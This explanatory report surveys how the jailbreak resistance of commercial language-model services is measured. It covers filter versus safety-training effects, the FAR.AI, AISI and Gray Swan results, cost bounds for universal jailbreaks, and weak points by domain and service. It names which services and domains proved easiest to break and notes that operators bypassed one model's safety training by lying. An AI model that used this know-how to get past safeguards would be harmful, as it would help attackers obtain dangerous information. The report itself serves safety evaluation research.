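SecureBio could find the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI had given it several versions of the system, including one with the biological classifiers turned off and one with no biological safeguards. Most outside testers can't make this comparison because they use a commercial model through its maker's service, with the filters running. Their tests measure what an attacker can get from the service. When an attack fails, the testers usually can't tell whether safety training or a filter stopped it.

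### Success rates with and without filters

For an attack to succeed against a filtered system, the model has to comply and the filters have to miss it. The system's attack success rate is therefore

(share of attacks the model complies with) × (share of those that the filters miss)

An attack success rate of 4% could come from a model that complies 80% of the time behind filters that miss one case in 20, or from a model that complies 4% of the time with no filters. The two services look equally safe, but an attacker who got around the first one's filters would succeed 80% of the time.

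Anthropic has published both the attack success rate and the increase in refusals of ordinary traffic for one of its systems. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained two filters, one for users' prompts and one for the model's replies. A language model produced the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by a language model. The success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, so the classifiers missed about one in 20 of the attacks that worked on the model alone. The classifiers also increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by about 24%.

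Human attackers did better than the ready-made prompts. No one found a universal jailbreak for an earlier prototype in more than 3,000 hours of attacks, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. When Anthropic opened a more practical version to the public for a week in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak. Making the filters more practical evidently weakened them, although the second group of attackers was also larger.

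The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), mainly reduces these drawbacks. A classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or one request in 2,000. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, it would mistakenly refuse at most about five ordinary requests per attack. The researchers report strong protection against universal jailbreaks after 1,700 hours of red-teaming.

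### FAR.AI's comparison of four services

The most detailed comparison of deployed systems comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley. In the summer of 2026, Timm and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through their paid APIs. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

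The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each domain had 72 requests. Half were technical questions that outside experts had reviewed, and half had an openly harmful purpose. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in a domain. To save money, the researchers first tried every attack on a few requests, then ran only the promising attacks on the full set.

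| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

An expert-guided attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both kinds of attack worked best in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited known weak points more efficiently rather than found new ones.

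Repetition explains very little of this. When the researchers sent all 360 requests unchanged, ten times each, Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Fable 5 with none.

The ranking also agrees with a monthly index from the security company F5. In *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026), Fable 5 entered the index at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

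Three automated judges scored each reply for compliance, relevance and specific harmful content. A reply had to pass all three, which is much stricter than checking only that the model didn't refuse. But neither the judges nor the researchers checked whether the instructions would work. Timm and colleagues doubt that errors in the replies would offer much protection, citing recent research which found that jailbreaks no longer make highly capable models much less accurate.

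### Signs of the filters at work

Timm and colleagues also recorded how often each service blocked an unchanged request before the model produced any text. A block at this stage comes from a filter, not from the model's own refusal. Fable 5's service blocked every request in every domain. The table shows the share that the other three blocked, averaged over the two kinds of request, and the expected cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search for the two systems that had any. (These costs come from a second calculation, described below, and differ from the averages above.)

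| Domain | GPT-5.6 Sol: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: expected cost | Grok 4.5: blocked | Grok 4.5: expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 90% | 99% | over $14,200 | 82% | over $14,200 |
| Chemical | 1% | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 11% | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 8% | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 88% | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

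Biology is the only domain in which Google's and xAI's services blocked most requests in advance. It is also the only one in which random search found no universal jailbreak for either service. This strongly suggests that the attacks in biology failed more because of filters than because of safety training. If training had been the main protection, the models would probably have resisted attacks in chemistry about as well as in biology.

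The pattern has exceptions. Grok 4.5's service blocked 39% of the chemical requests, yet chemistry was its cheapest domain to break. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked almost none of the chemical requests, yet the test found no universal jailbreak for it in that domain. Its resistance must have come from safety training or from filters that act later, and the test can't distinguish between them. In OpenAI's own tests without surrounding protections, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, so filters probably contributed a lot to its perfect result in cybersecurity.

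The judges' mistakes may also have hidden some universal jailbreaks in biology, making it look safer than it was. The judges missed 20 of 60 biology replies that people had labeled harmful. If they also missed a third of successes in the main test, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average and usually fall short of the 75% threshold. Some attacks did reach the threshold, since expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3.

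### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the total spent on random attacks, about $3,700, divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks found. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 jailbreaks at $278 each come to about $5,000. These totals cover the use of the models and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, and 63 slight variations on one idea are not 63 separate weaknesses. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate what a person would expect to spend before finding the first one:

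price of one attempt × attempts needed to test an attack × number of attacks tried

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adjusts expected cost upward if the successful attacks closely resemble one another. This correction can change which domain looks weakest. Cyber is Grok 4.5's cheapest domain by cost per jailbreak found, at $24. By expected cost, it is the most expensive of the four domains in which random search found any jailbreaks, at $206. The likely reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates.

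When no attack succeeds, the formula has no finite answer, because the number of attacks needed could be unlimited. The researchers then calculate how common universal jailbreaks could be without the test having found one. If a share q of all the possible attacks are universal, the chance that n random attacks include none is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−qn)

If a share q of attacks are universal jailbreaks, the chance that a test of n random attacks finds none falls to 5% when qn is about 3, a result that statisticians call the rule of three. With 1,000 attacks, q would be 0.3%. If universal jailbreaks were more common than that, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one. At a share of 0.3%, a random search needs about 334 attacks on average to find one. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each attack gives a lower bound on the average cost of finding a universal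 jailbreak. If each attack cost $40 to test, the bound would be about $13,400.

Timm and colleagues put the bound at $14,200 for every combination of system and domain without a success, including Grok 4.5 in biology. The bound therefore can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is harder to break than Grok 4.5 in biology.

The bound also depends on how many attacks the researchers tried. For the same system, 100 attacks with no success would have given a bound about a tenth as large, and 10,000 would have given one ten times as large. The bound applies only to random search through this collection of techniques. A skilled attacker might need far fewer attempts, and even a random search could succeed early by luck. If 0.3% of attacks were universal jailbreaks, one random search in 34 would find one within the first ten attempts.

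FAR.AI's announcement says that costs differ by more than a hundredfold, which compares the $58 average with a lower bound on expected cost. If expected cost is used for both, the bound is 69 to 139 times the cost for Grok 4.5 in the four domains where random search succeeded, and 24 to 46 times the cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference is still very large. But the announcement wrongly suggests that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain. The average included any jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain, and no jailbreak for Grok 4.5 was universal in biology.

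### Attacks that adapt, and attacks that don't have to

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target, because a separate search for every system and request would have cost too much. Some of their attacks included follow-up messages, but these were fixed in advance. The comparison therefore does not measure what a language model can find by reading replies and trying again, as in PAIR or the experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can work particularly well on the most robust systems, where fixed ones stop making progress.

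An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, shows how much this omission can matter. FAR.AI's test also found no universal jailbreak for it, but GPT-Red could still break it with prompt injections, a different kind of attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026) concluded that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". Fable 5 could resist all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks and still fail under a long search.

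*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at Cisco, a networking company, got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation. Success rates reached 88%, and no model resisted completely. This is consistent with FAR.AI's random search, which found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any of the four systems. A universal jailbreak is a single attack that has to work on at least 54 of 72 requests, whereas a high success rate over many conversations can come from different approaches to different requests.

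For some services, an attacker does not need to adapt. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, through its maker's official service. The model refused every harmful request made directly, but under three simple attacks it complied with 98 to 100% of requests in every domain. Developing or applying each attack took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours, and part of the weakness was already publicly known from the previous version. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability on tests of biology, chemistry and coding.

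A perfect refusal rate on direct requests is therefore almost useless for predicting how a model will behave under attack. FAR.AI found the same contrast in a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November 2026. According to *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), by Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests and up to 99.4% under attack. In an evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, British and American government testers found that the safeguards of the earlier Kimi K3 allowed it to help develop cyber exploits.

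The weakness in DeepSeek-V4-Pro is hard to repair because the model was released openly. A company can quickly add a filter to its own service, but it can't change copies that people have already downloaded and can run without any filters.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures resistance by the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. To count, the jailbreak must reliably elicit prohibited information that is about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. This criterion comes closer to measuring usefulness than FAR.AI's does. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested among models released up to October 2025.

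Some systems now take much longer to jailbreak. AISI tested two models, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert bypassed the first model's safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

Hours are a more natural measure of human effort than dollars, but two systems are too few to establish a rate of improvement. The time also depends on who does the testing and what they already know. Equally skilled experts may take minutes or a day, depending on whether they remember a suitable attack or start with the wrong idea. The seven hours also cover only the first discovery, and others can reuse the jailbreak unless the company detects and blocks it. For example, FAR.AI reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating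 Critical Research* that its testers got past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards before release, and that OpenAI fixed the weakness in time.

Progress has also been uneven. AISI found jailbreaks much more easily for harmful requests outside biology, even in the same model, and some systems released at about the same time could be jailbroken with basic, widely available attacks. According to the institute, domains differ because companies have built extra monitoring specifically for biological misuse and because a filter can be stricter where a topic has few harmless uses. Cybersecurity is harder to filter because attackers and defenders often ask the same questions. FAR.AI found heavy blocking in biology and little elsewhere for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, which fits this explanation.

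In February 2026 the institute reported an automated attack that succeeded against strongly defended systems.

AISI argues that dangerous capabilities will become cheap and widely available as the cost of building a model of any given ability falls, and that safeguards can delay this, though it does not expect them to prevent all misuse. Governments and companies could use the delay, sometimes called an adaptation buffer, to prepare. On this view, a system that takes seven hours to break can still be worth defending if most would-be attackers give up sooner or get caught while trying.

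### Why capability predicts so little

AISI found a weak correlation between capability, measured by scores on a difficult science exam called GPQA, and resistance (R² = 0.097). This seems at first to conflict with the capability-gap study by Panfilov and colleagues.

The capability-gap study's best-supported finding is about the attacker's ability, whereas AISI compared targets that all faced attacks from a public competition. An attacker's ability can matter a great deal even if more capable targets are no harder to break than less capable ones.

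A target's capability might also help and still produce a low R². Suppose that resistance depends on the model's capability and on its maker's work on safeguards, and that the two are unrelated. If differences in safeguards contribute nine times as much variance as differences in capability, then

R² = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10

which is almost exactly what AISI found. Among systems with equally good safeguards, the more capable ones would resist better, but the differences between companies would hide the pattern. AISI does attribute most of the variation to how much effort developers put into building and testing their defences. The same R² could arise if capability had no protective effect and the slight correlation had another cause, so these data can't settle the point.

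Panfilov and colleagues also used a different exam from AISI's and gave language models a set number of attempts, while AISI used attacks selected from those that people had written for the competition. Filters further weaken the link in commercial systems because they are separate programs that don't automatically improve when a company releases a more capable model. AISI warns that a more capable system may even be easier to attack if its defences don't keep up.

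### Newer systems and moving targets

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives success rates per attempt for models on sale in late 2026. Its tests of chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models and include single prompts and longer conversations.

| Model | Chemical: success in one attempt | Biological: success in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
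| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These low rates are for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, fifteen tries at a biological request would succeed at least once 36% of the time against Astra and 62% against Gemini 4 Neon, though the real figures are probably lower. Biology had the higher rate for all three models, the reverse of what AISI and FAR.AI found in earlier systems. However, Gray Swan's requests in the two domains may differ in difficulty, and the rates don't separate the effect of filters from that of training.

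Gray Swan also runs public contests. In one held from November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and got past the models' safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Among the models it ranked, the success rate was between 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each, so the average rate per attempt doesn't show how a typical participant did.

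A deployed system can also change after the test. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, on models from ten developers. Results for most models stayed flat between early October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%, under the same product name. Developers can tighten or loosen filters in a day without retraining the model, so a published success rate may not apply to the current system.

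Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government barred non-US citizens from using it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic could not separate users by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone. According to F5's *Adversarial Tales*, the company objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that every deployed model is open to similar attacks. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30.

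The model returned the next day with an additional classifier for cybersecurity requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of tests, but also flags some legitimate coding requests. Because the company built the classifier with this technique in mind, the result is good evidence that the repair worked but weak evidence about new techniques. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, after the classifier was deployed, so its cyber result applies to the repaired system, not the one Anthropic launched in June.

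### Evidence of real use

All these attackers were researchers, contestants or paid testers. People have also misused language models outside such tests. Timm and colleagues cite reports of individuals who used them to plan shootings and bombings, a terrorist group that used them in combat and daily operations, and states that used them for cyberattacks. But misuse doesn't always require a jailbreak, because a model may answer a question that looks harmless, and people can find jailbreaks without an automated search.

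Anthropic's report *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which Claude carried out most of the hacking. The human operators had first bypassed Claude's safety training themselves, by lying about who they were and what the work was for.

Developers' published reports on misuse give no figure for how often attackers use a language model to search for jailbreaks, and one would be hard to collect. A company can notice an account that sends hundreds of variations on a refused request, but it can't see a search that someone runs on a downloaded model. If the resulting prompt also works on the company's system, the company may have a record of only a single successful conversation.
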